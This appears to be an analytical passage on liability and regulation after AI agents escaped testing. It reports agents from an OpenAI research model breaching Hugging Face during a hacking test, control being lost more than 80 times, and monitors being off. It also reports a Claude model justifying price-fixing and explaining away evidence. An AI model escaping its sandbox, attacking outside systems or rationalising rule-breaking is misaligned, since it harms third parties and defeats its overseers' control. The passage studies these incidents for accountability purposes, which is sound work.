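Anthropic's system cards had described milder forms of both behaviours, including an episode in which Claude Fable 5 justified fixing prices in a business exercise after calling the practice unethical. A careful reader could have concluded that a Claude model might justify breaking a rule, but could not have known how far it would go, because Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within its limits.

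OpenAI's main culprit presents a different problem, because a model that its developer never plans to release would not normally get a model card.

| What mattered | Model document | Description of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's habit of explaining away inconvenient evidence | Yes, in a milder form | No |
| The connection to the internet at Anthropic | No | Only if someone had checked it |
| A prompt with no limits on where to look | No | Yes |
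| Safeguards and monitoring left off | No | Yes |
| OpenAI exercises that might have no solution | Partly, from earlier results | Yes |
| Who could stop the test after an alert | No | Yes |

The warning in the fifth row may be the most useful. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 exercises. A reviewer who saw that number next to a list of missing safeguards would have had good reason to ask what a persistent agent does when it cannot solve a task. Those 198 made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

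The second row counts against the view that describing the system is enough. If Anthropic and Irregular had documented their set-up before the test, they would have written that it had no internet access, since both believed this. OpenAI, which had tested its environment, would probably also have described it as isolated. A system document can contain the same mistake as a prompt, so someone had to try the connection to find out whether the description was true.

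Good model documentation is also in tension with safe testing. Testing a model with strong tools and few safeguards produces the most informative document, but it is also among the most dangerous things a developer does with a model, and the test needs its own document.

### One company in almost every role

In the invented Lisbon case, seven parties could blame one another. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI trained the model, built the harness, set the task and ran the agents. Its barrier relied partly on another company's software, and that supplier could share some of the blame, but only OpenAI decided to run this test with these safeguards missing. OpenAI should pay whether liability belongs to the maker or to whoever puts the agent to work, so the case is easy to decide but gives little help in choosing between those two views.

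Anthropic's incidents resemble a supply chain more closely, because Irregular built the environment and Anthropic supplied the model and the prompt. Either company could have checked the connection or watched the test as it ran, but each may have relied on the other to do so, as with the ownership check in Lisbon. Anthropic said that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", and has since set requirements for partners that test unreleased models without safeguards. That is a sensible way to run tests, but it does not determine how a court would divide damages between the two companies. In the British test, the developer and the operator were separate organisations, and the operator was a public body.

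The EU's revised Product Liability Directive would not help Hugging Face, because it covers only products on the market or in service, and the break-ins happened during testing. It also does not compensate companies. A negligence claim is still possible, and the warnings in May and June would be important evidence for it.

### The research exemption in the AI Act

The AI Act also focuses on AI placed on the market. Article 2 excludes research and testing before release, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

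The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment. A test that reaches a stranger's server seems to fit that phrase, but OpenAI and Anthropic intended to stay inside a simulation. A regulator could reply that the test should be judged by where the agent acted, regardless of what its developer planned. That reading would better serve the purpose of the exception, since outsiders face the same danger either way, but it stretches the definition.

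The Act could apply differently to models involved in the same incident. OpenAI described only its research model as pre-release. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI had continuing duties to assess its systemic risks and report serious incidents. The research model, which did far more of the damage, may fall outside the Act altogether. For Claude models that Anthropic tested before release and later sold, the test itself was probably exempt, but the results would be relevant to the risk assessment that the Act requires for the released model.

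The Commission could also rely on the duty in Article 55 to assess risks from a model's development. Signatories to the Code of Practice are likewise expected to evaluate risk during development. But the model report is due only before release, so a company could keep a dangerous research model for years without having to submit a report. The Commission has not publicly settled the scope of the exemption.

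### The state attorneys general

American states relied on general laws about business conduct, which had no equivalent exemption. California announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August, and at the end of September it served OpenAI with a subpoena ordering it to hand over information, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

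The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of other states that accused OpenAI of failing to test and deploy its technology responsibly. It says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, whereas OpenAI says the model was for internal use only. Whether the model was released could decide a case under the AI Act, but it matters much less to a state that objects to the danger itself.

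California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also says OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, quotes the attorney general, Rob Bonta: "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." In private claims, California's AB 316 already bars the defence that an AI acted autonomously.

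The suit makes two main claims:

- **Public nuisance.** This old doctrine deals with conditions that endanger a community, such as a polluted river. California argues that OpenAI's testing threatens critical infrastructure, institutions and the public. The claim suits a laboratory accident because it concerns an activity and does not require a product.
- **Unfair competition.** California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says that OpenAI misled its customers and the public about how safely it develops its models.

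The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, remove the alleged nuisance and give up profits from the conduct. It also seeks civil penalties. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) puts these at $2,500 per violation for each of the two OpenAI defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). If it counted each misleading statement that reached a customer, they could be far higher. Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim for compensation. The order probably matters more to the state than the money. According to the complaint, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and resumed it on 1 October. California can cite this as a reason not to rely on voluntary measures.

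Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports OpenAI's reply. A spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major laboratory had identified. He pointed to its published technical and independent reports and its stronger safeguards, and said that it would keep working with the attorney general. The first point may help OpenAI more in public than in court, because if every laboratory knew about the problem, it is harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. OpenAI has a better argument in that its agents got past the barrier through previously unknown flaws. The dispute is over whether OpenAI had to foresee those flaws or only the possibility that some agent would get out.

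The two sides also seem to differ on who first noticed the loss of control. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims to have learned of it from Hugging Face, days after the attack. In OpenAI's published account, its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its staff connected the alert to Hugging Face the next day. The difference matters because California alleges OpenAI did not monitor its tests as it had promised. As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on any of the claims.

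### When a safety statement becomes evidence

For the deception claim, California has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead people, but not that a product was defective or a customer was hurt. The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI promised robust monitoring and secure test environments, and that it failed to provide the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, its published policy on dangerous capabilities.

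Some of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own report, in which the company acknowledges that the monitors that read models' written reasoning were not running on this test. It also acknowledges that their current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. OpenAI can answer that it never promised to monitor every test this way, so the outcome may depend on a few sentences in its earlier documents. The company had also made safety commitments directly to the state. In October 2025, when OpenAI was changing its corporate structure, the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) announced concessions meant to ensure that OpenAI would prioritise safety.

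States had already used this approach against products. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June for marketing ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot allegedly gave users dangerous advice. California's suit extends this approach to statements about what happens inside a laboratory.

Private groups are also suing under the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other nonprofits joined, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. It cites further incidents, including a false report to the Philadelphia police. Private parties can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property themselves, an obstacle the attorney general does not face.

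A company might respond by publishing less, but California law limits that option. According to Fortune (2026), SB 53, a state law in force since January, requires major AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and forbids misleading statements about whether they do. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own commitments when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex. The frameworks concern catastrophes, meaning more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of property damage. The Hugging Face attack did far less harm than that, but a company can break a promise in its framework without causing a catastrophe.

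A company that has to make a statement can still make a vague one. "We take monitoring seriously" is almost impossible to disprove, while "we monitor every test that uses tools" is false as soon as one test runs without a monitor. The specific statement is far more useful to a regulator or a customer, but it is also more likely to lose the company a lawsuit. Courts could reduce this problem by treating a dated, specific statement that the company promptly corrects more leniently than a vague assurance it leaves in place. Such a rule should protect corrections like the one Anthropic made between July and September, because its first account made the models look safer than its later evidence did.
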